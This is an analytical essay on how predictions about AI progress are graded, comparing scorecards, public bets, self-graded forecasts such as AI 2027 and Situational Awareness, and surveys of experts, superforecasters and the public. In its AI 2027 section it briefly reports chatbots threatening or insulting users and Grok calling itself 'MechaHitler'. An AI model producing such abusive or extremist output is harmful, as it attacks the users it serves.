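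Musk qualified his 2024 prediction with "probably", but in 2025 he expressed certainty. According to Taylor's list, he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure". The deadline is therefore the end of December 2026, and because he said "for sure", he would get the worst possible score if he is wrong.

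Keenable counts Musk's prediction for 2025 separately from his 2020 prediction that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. The two were worded differently, but both were due in 2025, and the same slower progress would make both wrong. Under this method, someone who repeats one mistaken belief every year gets many misses, though it is less clear that they have made many separate mistakes.

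### A 16% forecast logged as a hit

The Ledger's one hit, listed under Yudkowsky's name, is that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but he never predicted this. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his forecast as a probability of at least 16%, which Paul Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Taken at face value, that figure means Yudkowsky thought AI would probably fail.

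Yudkowsky deserved credit relative to Christiano, who had said 8%, and "hit" is a reasonable way to record that he won the bet. But his 16% forecast doesn't belong in the same hit rate as Musk's and Amodei's predictions. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 16% to each of a hundred events, about 84 of them won't happen, and a scorecard like this would make that person look like a very poor forecaster.

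In the reverse case on Taylor's list, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and Taylor marked this as false. McLau's Brier score is 0.36 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71, so McLau's forecast was the better of the two by that measure, even though it was marked false. Keenable describes a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as explicitly probabilistic, but grades only the early end of the range he had called plausible.

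Without Yudkowsky's entry, the Ledger's record would be no hits out of four. If the editors had read Amodei as talking about Anthropic and allowed him a few extra months, it would be two out of five. The hit rate could therefore be as low as 0% or as high as 40%, depending on these two decisions.

### AI models as graders

Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the Ledger's verdicts on Hinton and the olympiad "blind", presumably without seeing the editors' decisions. Their verdicts matched the editors' both times. This gives some protection against careless or biased grading, but the editors wrote the test that the models applied. If the test is headcount, both models can confirm that headcount rose without detecting that Hinton was talking about ability. The Ledger's copy of his quotation, which omits the ten years, is labelled "not model-verified".

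Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated people, because the models were trained on much of the same text. Grok comes from xAI, which Musk founded, and his prediction is on the list.

The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade Amodei's prediction. Claude gave him an F, called the prediction "wildly off the mark", and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. It treated the prediction as a claim about all code, the reading least favourable to Amodei, and might have given a better grade if asked about Anthropic alone.

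### Bets with the terms fixed in advance

Many of these arguments arise because the graders wrote the tests after the prediction. In a public bet, two people who disagree have to agree on the terms before either knows the outcome.

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started the Long Bets Foundation to keep track of public predictions. In an article about its launch, Wired complained that people tend to remember only the predictions that came true. Under the foundation's plan, any sceptic could bet against a grand claim, and the foundation would track the wager until it was settled.

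Its first bet was the one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, sets out the rules:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat on a committee or name somebody for it. Those two choose a third member with a middle view.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know.
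3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and the three humans, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
4. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must at least equal that of two of the humans.

The loser's $20,000 goes to a charity that the winner picks. The Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet, appoints substitutes if either man is unavailable. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029, which partly addresses the traders' doubt that anyone would hold a proper test.

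The bet's terms have already prevented one false result. In 2014, contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that Kurzweil didn't claim victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a conversation with the bot to show how weak it was, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

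Even these rules don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. If there are three independent trials and the computer has a 50% chance of passing each, it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one and a 12.5% chance of passing all three. The committee will have to set the required number of passes, possibly when the two sides can already guess who benefits.

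Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the current approach to AI, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made a broader bet in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage consider four of the ten to be at the limit of what the best people can do, so AI must do at least two of those for Brundage to win.

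Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds he would need to be more than 91% confident to expect a gain, while 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning in early 2025. The odds are weaker evidence of confidence than they appear, because both men promised to donate their full stakes to charity whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

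A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, with broad discretion. The judges should ask whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has tried it. This avoids the problem that Metaculus has with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The judges will still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book. The two men have already amended the terms, softening the task on turning mathematical proofs into a checkable form after a mathematician raised concerns.

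Taylor graded Marcus's related forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. It was the only fully correct prediction in her sample for that year.

Other bettors have set their terms differently. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the eventual winner and his opponent agreed that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would settle any dispute. Moll (2026) records an August 2026 bet on economic growth between the philosopher William MacAskill and four opponents. Its terms adjust the stakes for inflation and account for rebounds from a recession, but there is no escrow, so payment depends on the loser's honour.

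Numerical terms don't prevent every dispute either. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person bet $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. Early that year the opponent was already asking for payment, arguing that the AI companies had easily met their revenue targets.

A bet also needs someone willing to take it. Vivek Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his predictions about AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. A scorecard doesn't need the forecaster's agreement, so it can include the powerful people whose predictions attract attention, most of whom never agree to any terms.

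### The case for keeping score

Without scorecards, the record of company leaders' predictions would consist largely of what they choose to remember. Newspapers reported Amodei's "absolutely true", and readers can see what was wrong with it because Redwood Research went back to the exact words. The Ledger does similar work on a small scale, publishing its test for each claim, archiving the sources and showing when a verdict changed. The day after its editors added Hinton's prediction, they withdrew the grade until they could check it properly.

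Scorecards are much less useful for ranking people or estimating how often they are right. If the Ledger's five settled predictions were a random sample, the one correct prediction would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Individual entries are more informative than the total, particularly when they show someone pushing back the same deadline each year.

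Keeping score may also discourage people from making checkable predictions, since a leader who says only that AI will be "transformative" never appears on Keenable's list. Redwood Research worried that its criticism of Amodei would have this effect, and promised to go out of its way to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term forecasts.

Some people have proposed better designs. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. A reader of Taylor's collection suggested a program that would gather every checkable prediction by about a hundred prominent AI commentators and grade them automatically. This would show how many predictions each person made, which none of the three collections can do. The program would still miss researchers who don't publish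 their forecasts, and it would need a way to grade predictions hedged with words like "probably".

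## Forecasters who grade themselves, and outsiders who grade them

Some forecasters publish grades for their own predictions. They know what they meant, which outsiders have to guess, but they also gain the most from generous grades, as Kurzweil's grades for himself suggest. Several people have graded the same text in a few cases, so readers can see how much the grades depend on the grader.

### The State of AI Report

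The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them in the following edition. They have graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

Under the authors' rules, a prediction is partial if it got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The event may have happened on a different scale than predicted, the trend may have appeared at a different company, or a number may have approached the threshold without crossing it. Partials made up 8 of the first 59 verdicts and 5 of the latest 10. For that latest year, the strict hit rate is 20%, and the rate with half credit for partials is 45%.

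The authors tell readers to be suspicious of partials, and they publish a short reason for each verdict. Some of the hits deserve suspicion too. In the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every verdict, three hits look like partials under the authors' own definition:

- They predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record score of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. Google's model scored 89.53% with about a fifth.
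- They predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations". The money they cite went to Anthropic, which also builds leading AI models.
- They predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. Their evidence is that Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and that cloud companies were building their own chips. A note adds that the next edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the authors say they never edit a prediction after publishing it.

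Regrading all three as partial would lower the strict rate to 43% and the half-credit rate to 55%, so the generous grading has little effect on either rate.

Two of the partials are stranger, because the authors graded them before the outcome was known. One was that opposition to data centers would sway some of the November 2026 elections, and the authors published their verdict before voting began. The other was that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 US election. The authors gave it half credit with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."

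They are stricter about lateness than Kurzweil was, though. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. By 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls, but they still count the prediction as a miss.

The forecasters argue that their 48% should not be compared with a coin flip, since most of their predictions are about unlikely events, and predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". However, at least five of the 69 predictions are roughly predictions that nothing unusual will happen, such as the one that Nvidia's challengers would fail to dent its position. Four of those five were hits and one was a partial, and without them the strict rate is 45%. One of the nine predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027", so next year's verdict on it will depend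 almost entirely on the grader.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought most people expected too much from technology too soon. On 1 January that year he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labelled each prediction "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

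Brooks (2026) grades his own forecasts by colour in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Once a year named in a prediction has passed, he colours it as accurate (green), too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have arrived early but aren't, in his view, what companies had promised. He thinks his predictions have held up pretty well, but that he was a little too optimistic overall.

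Brooks stopped updating his long tables of predictions in July 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) marked seven more dates as settled ahead of time, which left 19 predictions open, five of them "not in my lifetime". Six of the seven were "no earlier than" dates that he now considers safe. For example, he had said that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. He marked the seventh as a failure because he had expected suborbital tourist flights to be running more than once a week by 2026.

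A "no earlier than" prediction is right whether the event comes that year or sixty years later, so it can count as accurate and still be off by decades. Brooks acknowledges this, and calls his date for electric cars "probably wildly optimistic". But his caution wasn't trivial at the time. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars from around 2017, mostly by executives. Eighteen have come due, and he judges that none of those came true.

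His most debatable verdict is on Waymo, Google's robotaxi company. In 2018 he predicted that, before 2032, no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had what looked and felt like such a service in San Francisco, eight years early. He files the result under "hemming and hawing" because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

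Brooks has a reasonable case, since in 2018 "driverless" generally meant without human help. But a passenger who only cares that nobody is in the driver's seat would say he was eight years too pessimistic. He has also been inconsistent. For his prediction that such taxis wouldn't reach 50 big cities before 2028, he now accepts services with remote operators. That concession costs him nothing, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026. (Brooks also has a company that sells warehouse robots, and he contrasts their independence with Waymo's need for help.)

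Brooks was also generous in grading his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI *beyond deep learning* would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as that next big thing. But these models use deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. I would leave the prediction open.

Other people have graded him too harshly. According to Keenable's list of missed deadlines, he expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020. In his table, he made the much weaker prediction that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that it was over.

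Readers have also disputed Brooks's choice of measures. He judges progress in quantum computing partly by the largest number a quantum computer has factored. A commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (2026), a copy of a Hacker News discussion, calls this the wrong metric until error correction matures. The dispute affects one of Brooks's five new predictions for the decade to 2036, so it hasn't changed a verdict yet.

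### Four gradings of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario is a story divided into short time periods, so a grader first has to decide which sentences are predictions.

In autumn 2025, an outside reader's post, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), judged the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and about one month late. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded it less favourably in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimating that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of its pace. In April, someone who works on AI transformation in Hamburg posted results from the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which splits the scenario into 53 predictions and rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the 65% estimate to 70–90%.

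The tracker's author calls the 51% "directionally in line" with the 65%, but the 51% is the share of predictions that were correct, while the 65% is a pace of progress. If everything moved at exactly 65% of the scenario's pace, every prediction with a deadline would miss it, and the share correct would be zero.

The autumn reader's verdict of "one month late" is also closer to the authors' estimate of 65% than it sounds. It means that about five months of the scenario had taken six months in reality, which is 83% of the scenario's pace. At 65%, they would have taken nearly eight. However, the reader can't have been counting every prediction, because the scenario had a model scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified, the software-repair test, by mid-2025, and no model had done so by the end of the year.

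Lifland and Kokotajlo's own figure depends on how they averaged. For each of 15 quantitative predictions, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Grouping the predictions into categories and combining the categories gives 58–66%. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the first method because they think the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI. Their reason seems sound, and they settled on the lower grade, so forecasters who grade themselves don't always choose the more flattering figure.

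The forecasters could also grade the growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete against either their model or their published curve. That length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which events match the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The second comparison is fairer to readers, because they had seen only the published curve.

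Part of the rise between February and August may have come from the authors dropping their predictions about benchmarks for mid-2025 and computing for late 2025. The benchmark predictions included their worst benchmark miss, where the best score had risen by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The computing predictions had been mostly on pace, so dropping them could have lowered the result. The authors kept the prediction with the largest error, which used a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, but wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure.

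These choices matter because the authors use the pace to adjust their forecasts. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, they expect AI to automate coding in mid-2027. At 60%, they expect this in early 2028. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

The tracker's results look quite different depending on which labels count:

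| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Only 26% of the predictions are confirmed. Leaving out the untestable ones raises the 51% to 61%, and counting only those labelled "confirmed" or "behind" gives 78% confirmed. None of the six labels means "wrong", so a prediction that misses its deadline can only be "behind". The tracker's author writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, yet only four of the 53 predictions carry that label. Presumably many of the other late ones are labelled "emerging".

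The tracker and the authors give the same figures for SWE-Bench Verified. They differ on hacking, mainly because they assessed it at different times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought AI was very good at helping human hackers but were unsure how well it did alone. By April, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. The scenario had placed that ability in early 2027, so the tracker's author counted it as about a year early.

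Some of the scenario's vaguer predictions have no clear verdict. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excludes behaviour that users encouraged, but Grok's was only partly prompted, so the authors couldn't decide whether it counted. They also gave themselves credit for predicting that companies would update models "frequently". One reader had taken this to mean daily or weekly retraining on the news, and suggested a grade of B.

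The tracker's author says the scenario "struck me hard" on first reading, and praise from sceptics is more informative than praise from admirers. FutureSearch (2026), a group of forecasters, had studied the authors' models before publication and expected slower progress. A year after publication, the group wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

### Three gradings of *Situational Awareness*

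Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and predicted a race between the United States and China.

A year later Delisle (2025) checked the essay's growth rates against public data. In March 2026 Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, used Claude to grade the main claims and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. In June Edison, a forum user who runs a website with continuously updated verdicts, posted *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026).

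| Claim | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and algorithms keep improving at the stated rate | Roughly supported | Algorithms ahead | On track |
| Investment soars | On pace, but largest cluster behind | Ahead | On track (exceeded) |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Weakest measure so far | Somewhat behind | Behind, but no formal grade |
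| Open-source AI fades | Not graded | Missed | Wrong |
| US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Government response behind, deadline not reached | Open |
| AGI by 2027 | Not graded | Unresolved | Open |

The graders differ on investment because they divided the claim differently. Delisle separated total spending from the size of the largest single training cluster. Four big technology companies were due to spend about $320 billion in 2025, slightly more than the essay implied. But the largest clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, compared with about 300,000 expected from the trend. Harris and Edison report only the investment results that favor the essay.

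Whether Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast counts as a miss depends on the date used to judge it. Harris first called revenue his "clearest miss", because the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a reader objected that this was within a factor of two and that it wasn't even April. The reader was right that revenue was close to schedule. Delisle gives the essay's earlier checkpoint as about $10 billion in early 2025, and growth at a steady rate from there to $100 billion in mid-2026 would reach roughly $65 billion at the end of March.

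By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion. But Delisle had checked the forecast against each company separately, and by that standard the combined total doesn't count.

The table's verdict on algorithms is less certain than it appears. Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to add half an order of magnitude a year, a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency. Delisle estimated a total gain of between about 3.5-fold and 10-fold since GPT-4 and spread it over 15 months, which gave a yearly range centred near Aschenbrenner's figure. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 27 months before Delisle's audit. Over 27 months, the same gains come to between a quarter and just under half an order of magnitude a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's figure. Edison's "on track" rating for this claim cites Delisle's audit, so it has the same problem.

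Harris and Edison aren't fully independent either. Edison had read Harris's evaluation and used Claude for research and drafting. The scorecard contains at least one plain error. It lists the AI Impacts survey's 50% date as 2040, but the correct date is 2047.

They agree that Aschenbrenner was wrong about open-source AI, and Edison puts the best open models only three to six months behind the leaders. A commenter replied that these models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage. Edison conceded that the essay had claimed both that open models would fade and that secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead. The first claim looks wrong, but someone could reasonably leave the second open. Edison had graded them as one claim because the essay's case for locking down AI labs depends on both.

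Readers also disagreed about the race with China. Harris reported that competition had intensified as predicted, while one commenter saw no arms race. In reply, Claude cited espionage and chip smuggling, and said the answer depends on how an arms race is defined.

Of Edison's eight verdicts, three are "on track", two are "open", two are "pending" and one, on open-source AI, is "wrong". Only the last settles whether a claim succeeded or failed. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 22 of Aschenbrenner's claims, so its totals will differ from Edison's even if the two agree on all the facts.

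An "on track" grade can also rest on a different test from the one that would change the grade to "wrong". Edison grades as "on track" the claim that AI would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, citing a score of about 83% on a benchmark of office work. But the stated condition for changing the grade to "wrong" is that, at the end of 2026, AI still can't finish most entry-level office tasks without a person cleaning up afterwards. A model could score well on the benchmark and still need that cleanup.

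The AGI claim has a firmer deadline of 1 January 2028. Edison will mark it wrong on that date unless AI has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. He has asked readers to help define "meaningful" before then.

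## How experts, company leaders, superforecasters and crowds compare

The collections differ so much in whose forecasts they include, who decides the outcomes and how many forecasts have come due that their hit rates can't be compared directly. The table lists an example of each kind of collection.

| Collection | Who gets in | Form of forecast | Who resolves it | Share settled | Direction of error so far |
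|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | Two futurists | "Very likely" by 2000 | Eight later experts | All 100 | Expected too much |
| MIRI database | People who published a date for human-level AI | Mostly single years | Nobody officially | Most still open | Too fast |
| AI Impacts surveys | Published AI researchers | Years and probabilities | Nobody officially | A few of 39 tasks | Too slow |
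| Metaculus AGI questions | Anyone who signs up | Full distributions | Metaculus | 0 of 2 | Unknown |
| AGI Timelines Dashboard | Questions from three sites | Median and interval | The three sites | None | Unknown |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and recruited experts | Probabilities and quantities | The organisers | 38 of 172 | Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology |
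| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Invited experts, superforecasters and the public | Probabilities and quantities | Published data or a panel vote | A few | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 421 volunteers, many expecting AI soon | Medians and probabilities | The organisers | 10 of 11 | Mixed on benchmarks, far too low on revenue |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public claims | Remarks in interviews and posts | The editors | 5 of 11 | Too fast |
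| *AI 2027* | Its authors | A dated story | The authors and several readers | Most of the part about 2025 | Slightly too fast |

People who volunteered forecasts about AI have mostly overestimated the speed of progress, while people who answered an organiser's questions have mostly underestimated it. This difference may have as much to do with who chose the question as with who answered it. People who volunteer a prediction tend to choose something striking, such as AGI or the end of radiology. Organisers who need a question to resolve clearly look for something measurable, often a benchmark, and AI has improved especially fast on benchmarks. The periods also differ, since many of the MIRI predictions come from decades when AI progressed slowly.

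A fairer comparison needs one event that every group forecast. The best recent example is AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) offers $1 million for each of seven problems. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the other six Millennium Prize problems. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once, for about 88 hours in total. They solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by proving that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes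 a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the day after its release using several proof checkers.

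In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, AI researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey works out at about 2050, so a year of rapid progress hadn't brought the date any closer. The survey counts a task as "feasible" if a lab could get AI to do it within a year. Read literally, that definition makes the error slightly larger, because AI may have reached this milestone by September 2025, nine months after the researchers answered.

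The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered a similar question in August and September 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All three estimates correspond to a fairly steady chance of 4–6% a year. A solution came within twelve months of the survey, which had about a one-in-twenty chance at that rate.

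Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and the public's forecasts were similar. Because the groups differed so little, the biggest surprise of 2026 provides almost no evidence about whether to trust experts, superforecasters or the public.

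In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked. Panelists with low forecasts tended to think the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI couldn't produce. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

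### The fine print

LEAP's question depends on the Clay institute's verdict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's reports, explains that for that verdict, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

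The question about 2027 will almost certainly resolve No, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The experts' forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Someone who foresaw the Navier–Stokes result but overlooked the waiting period and said 90% will get 0.81. The median expert probably overlooked the waiting period too, since 10% is far too high for an outcome the rules made nearly impossible.

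Todd calls his own forecast, a 7% chance by December 2027, "woefully off". He had doubted that AI would move so quickly from solving hard problems with known answers to producing new insights. But he joined LEAP in August 2025, and if the 7% was his answer to LEAP's question, the forecast will score very well.

The question about 2030 could go either way. A journal would have to publish one of the solutions by the end of 2028, and the institute would have to rule soon after the two-year wait. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize, and 17 million lines of code is an unusual format for a journal article.

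Other forecasting sites asked about neighbouring events:

- *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, a play-money market, describes the milestone as a single AI system producing a formally accepted proof.
- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had forecast on it.
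- Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* asks who will solve the next problem, but not when.
- Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows a market on the institute's next award, whether or not AI is involved. Its rules generally exclude disproofs.

| Question | Forecast | Does Navier–Stokes count? | Does the Riemann hypothesis count? |
|---|---|---|---|
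| Researcher survey, 2024 | Median about 2054 | Yes | Probably |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% by 2030 | Once the institute accepts it | Once the institute accepts it |
| Play-money market, July 2025 | 31% before 2030 | Once it has formal acceptance | Doubtful, because a mathematician took part |
| Metaculus, date | Median December 2035 | After publication, if the AI worked independently | Probably not |
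| Metaculus, who is next | 40% | Probably | No, it came second |
| Next award | 38% before 2030 | Apparently not, because it is a disproof | If the institute awards a prize |

It is even debatable whether AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem "independently". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the result caused controversy. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI denies having looked at their work but can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

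These forecasts range from the late 2020s to 2054. Some of that spread arises because the questions set different conditions for journals, prizes and how much help a human may give, rather than because the crowds disagree about AI.

### What public figures said about mathematics

Hassabis's forecast looks good in hindsight. He said "a year or year and a half", and press coverage later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. The solution took 20 months and came from a different company.

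Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also did fairly well. Taylor quotes him in 2025 as thinking that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called a July 2025 forecast by Schmidt about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy". If this was the same forecast, the year he gave it ended two months before the Navier–Stokes result. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, so Schmidt's forecast was right in substance and Marcus was wrong to dismiss it.

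But one striking result is a poor basis for ranking individuals too. Marcus also made the only fully correct prediction about 2025 in Taylor's sample. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2025, which Taylor marked as false, but he missed by just over eight months.

Company insiders may also know less than people assume. The people running the experiment did not expect the Navier–Stokes result even days before it happened. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterward of the model and the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

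### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd compared how accurately several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

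Todd has a stake in this conclusion. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to compare after he knew how they had turned out. To his credit, he grades his own five formal forecasts in the same article, counting three as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow.

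LEAP's early results support his verdict on the public, who mostly expected less progress than the experts did. His verdict on superforecasters was more accurate in 2022 than it is in 2026, and the evidence for it comes mostly from forecasts made before ChatGPT. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. On LEAP, the two groups' forecasts have been close from the start, and superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some questions.

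The rule about company leaders is the hardest to test. It holds for Hassabis. It also holds for Dario Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code if he meant code at Anthropic, but not if he meant all programming. It doesn't hold for Elon Musk's repeated deadlines for AI smarter than any human. The AI Forecast Ledger also counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, though the meaning of "join" is debatable.

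A delay can be measured only once the event has happened, which makes company leaders look more accurate than they are. Suppose they make ten predictions, each for six months ahead. Five come true after a year on average, and the other five still haven't come true after three years. Someone who looks only at the five that came true will conclude that leaders are off by six months on average. A better test would list every dated claim by a fixed set of executives before checking any of them, but nobody seems to have done this.

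Most of the predictions for 2025 graded in Taylor's collection overestimated AI, which gives a very different impression from Todd's article. Both can be right, because Taylor collected notable claims by individuals, while Todd relied largely on surveys.

### Whether the measures favour optimists

Todd's results also depend on what the forecasters were asked to predict. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in measures of research publishing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A ranking of forecasters would therefore have favoured optimists if it used benchmarks alone and more cautious forecasters if it used the other measures.

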